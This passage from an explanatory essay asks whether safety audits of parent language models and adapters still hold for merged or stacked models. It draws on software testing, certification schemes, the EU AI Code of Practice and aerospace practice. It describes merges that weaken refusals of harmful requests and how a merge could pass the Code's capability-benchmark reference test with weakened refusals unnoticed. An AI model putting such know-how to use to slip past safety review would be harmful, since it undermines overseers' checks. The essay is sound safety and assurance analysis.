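before anyone varies the merge weights. With five possible merge weights for each adapter, the triples alone give more than 18 million models. Testing each pair once on 3,000 prompts, with a single choice of merge weights, would take 14 million runs.

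Software testers face a similar explosion in the number of combinations and often test only pairs. If a program has three on-off settings, four tests cover every pair of values: all off, and each of the three ways to turn two on. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system to find how many conditions it takes to trigger a real failure, and compared them with earlier studies. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added further data. The table shows the percentage of failures that at most one, two, three or four interacting conditions could trigger.

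| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions, and according to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has found one that did since. The 2010 guide estimates that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect. A set of 97 adapters has almost a billion combinations of six.

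Software testers avoid such numbers by covering many combinations with each test. In principle, ten tests could cover every pair of the 97 adapters in all four states: both present, both absent, and either one present without the other. The first test uses no adapters, and each adapter goes into a different set of five of the other nine tests. There are 126 such sets, enough for all 97 adapters. Any two sets overlap, and each includes a test that the other lacks. But those nine tests would stack about 54 adapters at a time, which nobody would deploy. A pass would not clear any particular pair, because the other adapters also change the model. If developers use at most three adapters at once, each test can include only three pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 1,552 tests.

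The limit of six may not apply to weights either. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that software failures involve few conditions because most decisions in a program depend on few variables. In avionics software, 94% of the 7,685 branching decisions they examined depended on one or two variables. A neural network's output depends on sums over a very large number of weights. Suppose that a model refuses a request by a margin of 1 and each of seven adapters reduces that margin by 0.15. If the effects add, any six adapters leave a margin of 0.1, so every test of six or fewer would pass, but all seven together make the model comply. In this example, the number of adapters needed for a failure depends on the size of each effect, even without the cross term between layers.

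Merge weights are continuous, so they also lack the small set of distinct values that makes software testing manageable. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest dividing the range of a continuous setting into classes whose values should all behave alike. But a tester does not know where those divisions lie for merge weights, and the drilling adapters went from helping to hurting within the range the researchers tried.

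Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* that scores for pairs cannot rule out conflicts among three adapters when every pair looks safe. Such failures have already occurred in agents, where some combinations of three harness updates were unsafe although every pair was safe. To learn how common this is for adapters, researchers could take stacks that fail a safety test and find the smallest subset of each that still fails. Software testers got similar evidence from error reports.

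## How software certificates and EU AI rules treat a product built from assessed parts

Software companies can't test every combination of components either, yet they sell products built from separately assessed parts. Certification schemes therefore need rules about which results a developer may reuse. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) rates how securely software is built. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage keys. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the four written for AI models.

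| Scheme | What it covers | What carries over | What needs a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | The build of one file | Nothing, since each component keeps its own level | The build of the combined file |
| Common Criteria (smart cards) | A product's stated security claims | The chip's test results, for a limited time | How the application uses the chip, and the finished card's resistance to attack |
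| FIPS 140-3 | One exact version of a module | The module's own validation, if nobody alters it | Any altered copy; the rest of the product is outside the certificate |
| EU Code of Practice | A provider's judgement that a model's risks are acceptable | Exemptions from outside evaluation and some reporting | Risk scenarios and capability benchmarks for the new model |

In all four schemes, someone either checks the combined product or leaves it outside the certificate. These rules are evidence of what engineers and governments accept as good practice, but they do not prove that a claim about the parts is still true of the whole.

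### SLSA rates each build separately

A build turns source code into the file that users run. SLSA's *Security levels* rates builds from 0, which has no requirements, to 3. At level 1, the build automatically produces a provenance record of who built the file, how, and from what inputs. At level 2, a hosted service generates and signs this record, so any later change to the file can be detected. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and stops code that runs during the build from accessing the signing keys.

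A program's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its components, so a program built at level 3 may contain a library built at level 0. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* gives a practical reason. If every component had to reach a level before the program could, developers would have to begin at the start of the supply chain, with the least risky component, and everyone downstream would have to wait. Independent ratings let developers work in parallel and start where the risk is greatest. SLSA's designers say they learned this from introducing other security controls at Google.

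Suppose a program uses 200 libraries, and an abandoned one has no provenance record. The program can still reach SLSA level 3 because levels are not transitive, but its users have to investigate that library themselves. If levels were transitive, the program would stay at level 0 until someone repaired the library. SLSA accepts this tradeoff and states that a level alone cannot show that a file is "safe". Levels also don't cover the quality of the code or the trustworthiness of its developers.

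SLSA's requirements do extend to the systems that produce the evidence, including any company-supplied build machine that helps write the provenance record. A similar rule for model audits would cover the software that runs the test prompts and the classifier that scores the answers, but not the models the audited model was derived from.

A merge is a kind of build, with the parent models as inputs. A level 3 record could show that a published file was made by merging two particular parents using TIES and given merge weights. For adapters, a signed record of the base model used in training would be more reliable than a configuration file that anyone can edit.

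Merges are also easier to verify than most builds. SLSA calls a build reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file, and describes a stronger check in which independent platforms repeat the build and compare results. Some software is hard to build this way, but a merge is a short calculation that anyone with the parents' files can repeat if the record specifies the random seed, the software and the number format. A matching result would confirm that the published model was made by applying the stated recipe to the audited parents, which every transfer argument assumes. It would not show whether the model refuses harmful requests.

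### Common Criteria reuses a chip's results for a limited time

A Common Criteria evaluation begins with a document that lists a product's security claims and assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory tests the product against the list, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The document resembles a contract in program verification, but most evaluations rely on testing and expert review rather than proof.

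The standard's general class of requirements for composition applies when a dependent component relies on services from a base component. The evaluator compares what the dependent component needs with what the base evaluation covered, tests the two components together, and looks for weaknesses that arise from combining them. The assurance packages for this route cover only attackers with limited skill and resources, because the evaluator may see too little of the base component's design to support a stronger claim.

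Smart cards have to withstand stronger attackers, so they have a separate procedure called composite evaluation. One company typically makes the chip and another writes the application that runs on it, such as a payment program. The laboratory that tests the chip writes a report for the laboratory that tests the application. The report summarises the attacks it tried, the results and the precautions the application has to take. For example, the application might have to use certain built-in functions of the chip to protect the chip's keys against an attacker who measures its power consumption.

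The application's laboratory checks that the application follows the precautions, then tests and attacks the finished card, without repeating the chip's evaluation. The chip's report normally has to be less than 18 months old. After that, the chip's laboratory must reassess the chip against newer attacks, even though the chip itself has not changed.

An adapter on an audited base model resembles an application on a chip, so model auditors could write the same kind of report. The base model's auditor could list which attacks succeeded and which failed, along with conditions for safe use, such as keeping a particular system prompt. Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a report would be useful, since the results of attacks on the original chat models predicted fairly well how most of their mathematics merges would respond to the same attacks.

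The analogy is weaker for the claim that the base stays safe. A smart-card chip can physically prevent an application from reading protected memory, whereas an adapter can change the signals in every later layer of its base model. An averaged model has no intact platform. Evaluators still test the finished card by attacking it, even though its parts are intact and have a documented interface, so their practice doesn't support skipping that test when the parts are not intact and have no such interface.

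### FIPS 140-3 validates one exact module

The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3. A certificate names the module's version and the environments in which a laboratory tested it. An accompanying document defines the module's boundary, and the validation covers only what is inside it.

Embedding a validated module in a larger product does not make the product validated, though the company may advertise that the module is inside. Suppose a messaging app encrypts every message with a validated module and also saves an unencrypted copy on the phone. The module works as certified, but anyone who gets hold of the phone may be able to read the messages.

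If a developer changes the module's code, even harmlessly, it becomes a new module without a validation. The company can submit it for revalidation, and for limited changes the laboratory can concentrate on what changed. Software modules must also check their own integrity before they operate, so that an altered copy fails the check.

A vendor may affirm that an unchanged module still works after being moved to an untested operating system, but the validation programme makes no statement about whether it works correctly there. The same problem arises with language models when the weights stay fixed but the numerical precision changes, as Eamaz and Soltanalian found with GPT-2.

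Under a rule like this, a merged model would not inherit either parent's certificate, because its weights differ from both parents' weights. If the adapters are stored separately, the base model's file would still match its certificate, but that certificate would describe the base model running alone. The stack would be in the same position as the messaging app.

### A merge under the EU Code of Practice

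The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would affect only 5 to 15 providers, so it does not apply to most people who publish merges.

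Appendix 2 of the chapter allows a signatory to judge, separately for each systemic risk, that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. Suppose a signatory fine-tunes a medical version and a coding version of a large model, then averages the two.

The medical version can serve as the "safe" reference model if it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report. It can also qualify without that assessment if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In both cases, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

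The signatory must know enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities, behavioural tendencies and safety measures, among other things. The Code treats this requirement as met for a signatory's own models. For another company's model, it does so only if the signatory has all the information needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. Downloading an open-weight model provides the weights but not necessarily the rest of that information.

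**Checking for new routes to harm.** The signatory then identifies the merged model's risks and considers whether it can foresee any materially different route to harm. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

**Running benchmarks.** The merged model has to take light-weight but state-of-the-art tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The Code does not name the tests. Every score must be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error, although the signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Here are some invented scores:

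| Benchmark | Medical version | Coding version | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 71% | 72% | 70% |
| Hazardous biology | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| Hacking | 30% | 50% | 46% |

The merged model scores below the medical version on general ability and biology, and below the coding version on general ability and hacking. Because the status applies to one risk at a time, the signatory could apparently use the medical version as the reference for biological risk and the coding version for cyber risk. The merged model passes both comparisons, although neither parent is strong in both biology and hacking. A plan that requires both abilities would rely on a new combination, like the two capabilities in Spera's theorem, and the signatory would have to notice it when looking for new routes to harm.

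There must also be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase.

The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but gives no number. Sampling error alone can require a large margin. If the medical version and the merged model each answer a separate random set of 1,000 biology questions, the merged model must score about 3.6 points lower before the signatory can be 95% confident that its true score is no higher than the medical version's, so the three-point gap in the table is too small. With 2,000 questions each, a gap of about 2.6 points would be enough. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the margin further.

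If all these conditions hold, the signatory doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its model report. If the merged model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the report updates that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. The signatory must still evaluate the model itself and explain in its report to the AI Office how the reference and the new model meet the criteria. Most of what the exemptions remove is therefore outside scrutiny, so the assessment relies more on the provider's own judgement.

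The reference model can lose its status later, for instance if researchers discover that the medical version gives useful help with weapons. The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. Other parts of the Code may require it to act sooner if the merged model's own risks are no longer acceptable. A safe reference model keeps its status until someone finds a reason to withdraw it, unlike a chip's report, which expires on a schedule because attacks are expected to improve.

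### Equal capability and equal safety

The required benchmarks measure a model's capabilities rather than its refusals, which is sensible for some risks. If the reference model is acceptable because it has too little knowledge to help with a biological weapon, a merged model that has no more should be acceptable too, even if it refuses fewer requests.

The argument fails if the reference model has dangerous knowledge and is acceptable only because it refuses to share it. A merge can then increase the risk by weakening those refusals, without changing any capability score. Something similar happened in the Gemma sweep, where mixing in a little of the base model sharply worsened the toxic-language score but barely affected ordinary performance. Toxic language is not one of the Code's four named risks, and that Gemma model is much too small for the safety chapter to apply. But if a merge weakened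 refusals about weapons in the same way, a capability benchmark would not show it.

The condition about known differences in safety measures could cover this case, but a signatory that has not tested the merged model's refusals may not know of any difference. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues reported merges that were less safe than every parent, so it would be hard to call such a loss unforeseeable. A careful signatory would therefore test refusals as well, with plain requests and under attack. The Code's ordinary rules support this, because they require evaluations of safety measures under attack to the extent that the case for release depends on those measures.

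### When someone else makes the merge

The Act's duties fall on a model's provider, so they depend on who performs the merge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a provider that merges versions of its own model as still developing the same model, and its duties continue. Under the Code, it can reuse earlier assessments of the model that are still appropriate. If the merge materially changes the model's abilities or tendencies in a way that undermines the case for its safety, the provider must complete a full assessment and update its report before release.

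An outside developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change in European Commission (2025) is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

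A merge involves almost no computation. The guidelines estimate training compute for a standard language model as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Averaging two models takes one addition and one division per weight, or 2 × *P* operations. The ratio is

$$\frac{6PD}{2P} = 3D$$

which does not depend on the size of the model. One of the guidelines' examples has 3.8 billion weights and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Averaging two such models takes about 7.6 × 10⁹ operations, roughly 10¹³ times less. A developer could repeat the merge three trillion times before reaching the one-third threshold.

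Searching for good merge weights takes more compute, but not enough to matter. Ten million test runs of 500 tokens each, as in the earlier example with 1,000 merge settings, would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on this model, or 0.05% of its training compute.

The result could differ if the developer also had to count the training behind the added weights. For a merged model, the guidelines include the compute used to train the combined weights in the cumulative total, but they do not specify whether the same method applies to the one-third test. For ordinary merges, it would seldom matter. If two parents share a base and each fine-tuning run took 1% of the base's compute, the added training comes to 2%. But if a developer merges two separately trained models that took the same amount of compute, the second adds 100% of the first one's compute, well above a third.

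The cumulative rule can also affect a company that merges models it trained itself. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, but their merge counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵. The law would presume that the merged model has the capabilities of the most advanced models, even if it performed worse than both parents. The company could contest this presumption.

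The European Commission chose a compute threshold because it expects additional training above that level to change a model significantly. That is reasonable for training, but the compute used in a merge does not indicate how much the merge changes the model's behavior. Averaging a model with an identical copy takes as many operations as averaging it with an "uncensored" version, but only the second merge weakens the model's refusals, as it did in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

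The compute threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that such a merge significantly changes systemic risk if the original model is advanced enough. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with exceeding the one-third threshold. It says the threshold is high so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive paperwork.

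So the third developer in the opening case would probably not become the provider of the merged model and would have no duty under the general-purpose model rules to test it. Other duties may apply if the developer builds the model into a product. The original provider keeps some responsibility if its model has systemic risk, because the Code calls for safety measures that, given how the model is released, can withstand tampering such as fine-tuning attacks. But the original provider cannot test merges with models it has never seen.

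### What regulators can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's Q&A on the Code. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

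The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but providers may use other means. The guidelines are not legally binding either. They describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A court could therefore reject the one-third test, or accept that a provider applied the "similarly safe or safer" rule correctly. Neither ruling would establish how often the merged model complies with harmful requests.

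Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises the current system because providers still partly define safety by their own criteria. They decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For a merge under Appendix 2, these choices would include the reference model for each risk, the benchmarks and the width of the safety margin. The AI Office could then see, for example, that a provider had used different parent models as references for biological and cyber risk, and could ask for a test that combines the two.

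## Component qualification in aircraft, cars and rockets

Aircraft makers buy much of their software from suppliers, who would like to prove it safe once and sell it many times. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and examines other components as parts of one of these. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explains in *Composition of Critical Properties* that no single component can make an aeroplane safe, though one can easily make it unsafe. He adds that examining everything in context is becoming ruinously expensive. Regulators have responded with rules for reusing evidence about a component without certifying it on its own.

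### Reusing software in another aircraft

Suppliers used to have two ways to reuse approved software. They could resubmit all the evidence and repeat the work, or trace the software back to its earlier approval and argue that the approval still applied. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) added a way to pass the evidence from one company to another. Typical components are operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols.

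The evidence follows DO-178B, an industry standard that lists objectives for developing and testing airborne software. For each objective, the supplier claims full, partial or no credit. Full credit means the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, has no work left on that objective. If any work remains, the credit is partial, even if the supplier has described every step. The supplier also states the assumptions behind each claim, for instance that the integrator will use the same compiler with the same settings. An integrator that breaks an assumption gets no credit for that objective.

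The supplier hands over the program with its requirements, design and test procedures. It also provides an analysis of any behaviour that could harm the surrounding system, a list of unresolved faults, and a list of the tests that each adjustable setting affects. The supplier must keep a record of all customers, so that if one finds a fault on an aircraft, the other customers learn of it.

The integrator then has to confirm the assumptions and decide whether the unresolved faults matter in this aircraft. The integrator also measures timing and memory use on the actual computer, traces how the component and the other software affect each other, and tests them together. According to the FAA, suppliers typically cannot meet the objectives for integration testing themselves.

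The FAA writes an acceptance letter for the component only after certifying a product that contains it, so the first acceptance always rests on a complete system. Later integrators can rely on the letter without a new FAA review of the component's data, as long as they leave the component unchanged, respect its stated limitations and find no new concerns. The letter does not cover modified versions, and a component accepted in one project is not automatically approved for the next.

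### Partitions between programs

Aircraft functions used to run on separate computers. In integrated modular avionics, programs from different suppliers share one computer, called the platform. DO-297, the industry guidance for this arrangement, divides the work into six tasks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the guidance, with some changes, in *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018).

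| Task | Subject | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platform or module | Which resources and protections it provides, and under what conditions |
| 2 | One application | That it keeps to the platform's conditions |
| 3 | All applications on the platform | That the whole set keeps to those conditions and the configuration is right |
| 4 | Aircraft | That the installed system works |
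| 5 | Changes | What a change affects and which checks to repeat |
| 6 | Reuse | That an accepted component suits its new use |

The platform's conditions make up its usage domain, an exhaustive list of settings and rules that users must respect for the platform to keep its documented properties. EASA raises the familiar concern that applications verified separately by different companies may not behave as intended once they share the platform. DO-297 addresses this concern with composability, which here means that adding an application does not invalidate any requirement already verified for another. (In the landing-gear study described earlier, the same word meant that components keep their structure.) The developer of a composable system can verify applications one at a time instead of retesting each on the full system.

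This is a working example of transfer, and it depends on robust partitioning. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines robust partitioning for chips that run several programs at once on separate cores. Resource partitioning means that no program can corrupt another's code, data, inputs or outputs, or use more than its share of common resources. A hardware fault that belongs to one partition must not harm the others. Time partitioning means that a program never exceeds its allotted running time, however busy the other cores are.

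Programs can interfere with each other even if they exchange no data. Suppose two programs on separate cores must each finish within 10 milliseconds, and each takes 6 milliseconds when it runs alone. If they compete for the same memory when they run together, and each slows to 11 milliseconds, both will miss their deadlines even though each passed its test alone. With robust partitioning, an engineer could measure each program's longest running time in isolation and rely on that measurement whatever other programs are running.

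The FAA therefore allows separate verification on platforms that have both kinds of partitioning. On other platforms, developers may test a component separately only if they have prevented or limited the interference that affects it. Otherwise they must test it with all the software running in its intended final configuration. For software of moderate criticality that needs no partitioning, developers may skip the interference analysis, but then they may not verify components separately.

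Even with good partitions, some checks require the whole system. For the most critical software, developers must check that total demand does not exceed the chip's resources when everything is running. They must also test the data that programs deliberately exchange.

If adapters had an equivalent of robust partitioning, the owner of the library of 97 adapters discussed earlier could audit each adapter once, along with the partitioning itself, instead of testing 4,656 pairs. But stacked adapters change the same stream of signals, and nothing in a standard model confines each adapter's effect to its own part of that stream.

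European and American regulators differ in how they formally recognise components. EASA does not issue acceptance letters for components, and gives formal credit only through an equipment authorisation for a platform or for applications installed on one. This authorisation does not establish that the platform suits a particular system. Under a draft revision of the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, the company seeking approval must likewise show that every reused component suits its new environment.

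### Car parts designed before the car

Car suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes what the part's safety requirements and surroundings will be, develops the part to suit them, and documents these assumptions for the carmaker.

For example, the maker of a chip for brake controllers might assume that a separate circuit will detect a frozen chip and restart it within 10 milliseconds. A carmaker that uses the chip must confirm that the car has such a circuit. If the car's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the carmaker can replace the circuit, ask for a different chip, or analyse whether the brakes remain safe with the longer delay. The supplier's tests remain valid, but they do not show whether this car is safe.

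ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI in road vehicles. A neural network developed out of context would need further assumptions about its inputs, such as which cameras supply them and what roads and weather they show. A carmaker could check many of these assumptions without altering the network, so the finished car would still contain the network that the supplier tested. Merging, by contrast, alters the parent model that was tested.

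### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board found that the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). The system's design and software were almost the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

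One routine in the software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the extra running time let the ground crew restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. The routine had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that Ariane 5 would use the same software as the earlier rockets.

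The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

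Engineers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that might become too large and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload and because they believed that physical limits or wide margins kept those variables safe. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so testing the unit against its specification could not reveal the problem.

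The system tests did not reveal the problem either. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their arguments as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or on previous use in Ariane 4. After the accident, simulations that combined the unit's software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

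Lions describes two ways to have caught the error. Engineers could have tested the real unit, or nearly all of it, using the Ariane 5 trajectory. They could also have declared the unit's limitations, which would have allowed someone to compare its permitted values with the new trajectory on paper. The second remedy is a form of transfer, although Ariane is usually cited as a warning against trusting proven components. This remedy would have worked without a system test if the engineers had recognised the limit and written it down.

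The European Space Agency adopted both remedies. In *Ariane 501* (1996), it promised tests of the unit's electronics on real trajectories, deliberate overlap between equipment tests and whole-rocket tests, and a regular exchange of information. Equipment makers would report how their units behave and fail, and the rocket's designers would report how they intend to use them.

Merging can also carry over functions that the new system does not need, like the alignment routine. The FAA's rules for reusable components require integrators to deal with such functions, for instance by keeping them switched off. A developer who merges a medical model for its knowledge of drugs cannot switch off the rest of its fine-tuning in this way, because the same weights carry both.

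### Rushby and Leveson

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) proposes certifying software components separately by extending assume-guarantee reasoning from program verification to certification. In one example, the software for an engine controller sends thrust data to the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft. Both programs share a computer. An auditor would certify each program on stated assumptions about the other and then conclude that the two are safe together.

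Rushby (2011) argues in *Composing Safe Systems* that failures in systems built from components generally come from unintended or incorrect interactions. Partitioning can remove the unintended ones, and engineers can then verify the rest. But partitions in the computer do not cover domino failures, in which one component's failure leads to another's, or interactions through the physical equipment that the programs control, both of which Rushby lists in *Modular Certification Research Activities*. In slides on *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby says that guaranteeing critical properties from components is currently infeasible and presents it as a research goal.

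Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, begins with the whole system. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes her approach, in which the analyst works backwards from possible accidents to the hazards and unsafe actions that could lead to them. Safety emerges from the properties of the system's elements and its environment, so an accident can happen without any component failing. Gleirscher and Kugele give the example of a mobile robot that kills someone because its designers never gave it the ability to stop early for moving obstacles.

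Rushby and Leveson agree that safety is a property of the whole system, but they differ over how far engineers can argue for it from the components. Rushby hopes to infer the system's safety from guarantees about its components, once engineers have controlled how the components interact. Leveson's approach starts with an analysis of the whole system, and a component's guarantee is useful only after that analysis has shown which guarantees matter. The two approaches can be combined, because engineers can divide a system-level requirement into requirements for components. Gleirscher and Kugele's survey found too little research on how to do this.

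The Ariane failure fits both accounts. An analyst using Rushby's method would look for an unstated assumption about the trajectory, while one using Leveson's would ask which commands could make the rocket veer off course and what could cause them. For merged models, neither method currently supports a claim of safety based on component audits alone. Rushby's requires control over unintended interactions, which merging does not provide. Leveson's requires an analysis of the merged model in its actual use, which the parent models' auditors may know nothing about.

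### A safety manual for an adapter

An adapter developer could still use the aviation format and publish a safety manual stating the audit's assumptions. The table outlines one for an adapter whose audit measured refusals of harmful requests. A file's hash is a short code computed from its contents, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Assumption | Example entry | Can an integrator check it today? | Does meeting it keep the audit result valid? |
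|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | Hash of the exact base model | Yes | Yes, for the adapter used alone |
| Method of use | Adapter kept separate from the base weights, at a stated precision | Yes | Yes, for the adapter used alone |
| Permitted companions | None, or a list of named adapter files | Yes | Only for combinations that someone has tested |
| Merge weights | 1 for every adapter | Yes | Only for values that someone has tested |
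| Size of companions' updates | Total norm of at most 2 | Yes, from the files | Unknown |
| Signals entering each adapted layer | Stay within a stated range | Only on sample prompts | Unknown |

An integrator can check most of these conditions in minutes. For example, comparing hashes would have caught the wrong-base adapter that Aharon and colleagues found, even if its configuration file had been wrong.

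The last column is harder to fill in. The FAA requires a supplier to justify that the original acceptance remains valid whenever the assumptions hold. Nobody can yet justify a size limit in this way for adapters stacked on a language model. The proofs described earlier give usable limits only for small networks or for edits to the last layer, and even a small update can weaken refusals if it points in a sensitive direction.

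Merge weights have a similar problem because safety can drop sharply between neighbouring settings, as it did in the Gemma sweep. A manual would therefore have to list individual values instead of approving a range. If the owner of 97 adapters allowed any pair, with five possible merge weights for each adapter, there would be 4,656 × 25 = 116,400 stacks to test, so a practical manual would permit far fewer.

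In the FAA's terms, the developer could claim full credit for testing the adapter alone on the named base. It could claim at most partial credit for a stack's refusals, because the integrator would still have to repeat the refusal tests, including attacks, on the finished stack. The manual could save time by supplying the prompts, the scoring method and a list of attacks that already succeeded.

The supplier's duty to keep a list of customers would be hard to apply to public adapters. Anyone can download one without telling its developer, so the developer would not know whom to warn about a newly discovered fault. A signed build record for each merge, like those in the SLSA scheme, would at least let users check whether their model contains the faulty adapter.

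### Unchanged components and rewritten weights

These industries differ from model merging mainly because a qualified component runs unchanged in the final product, whereas an averaged model no longer contains the components that the auditors tested. An operating system accepted for one aircraft is the same code in the next, and the Ariane unit ran essentially the same software on both rockets. Engineers therefore have to check whether the new environment meets the assumptions made for the original one.

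When someone modifies an accepted component, the FAA's rules require the developer to trace which parts of the software the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. This saves work when a change affects only a few functions. If a developer averaged two fully fine-tuned models, this analysis, like program slicing, would mark the whole merged model as affected, and the developer would have to do a full audit.

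Stacked adapters are closer to aircraft software because stacking leaves their files intact. They resemble programs that share a processor without robust partitioning, and the FAA's rule for such programs applies directly to them. The components must be tested together in their final configuration unless the interference between them is under control. For an adapter, that configuration includes the base model, every other adapter in the stack and the merge weights.

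The routing service described earlier, which sends each request to one of two parents, comes closest to a partitioned system. Its developer could rely on the parents' audits, but would still have to check that each parent receives the kinds of requests its auditor tested it on, to avoid repeating the Ariane mistake.

A merged model is also easier to test as a whole than an aircraft or a rocket. Aviation companies reuse evidence partly because integration tests and test flights are expensive, and nobody can test a rocket's full flight on the ground. A developer can merge models with a short calculation and run the entire refusal audit on the result before anyone else uses it, so there is much less reason to rely on the parents' audits for a single planned merge. The case for reusing component audits is stronger for a large library of adapters, where users choose their own combinations and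 nobody can test them all in advance.
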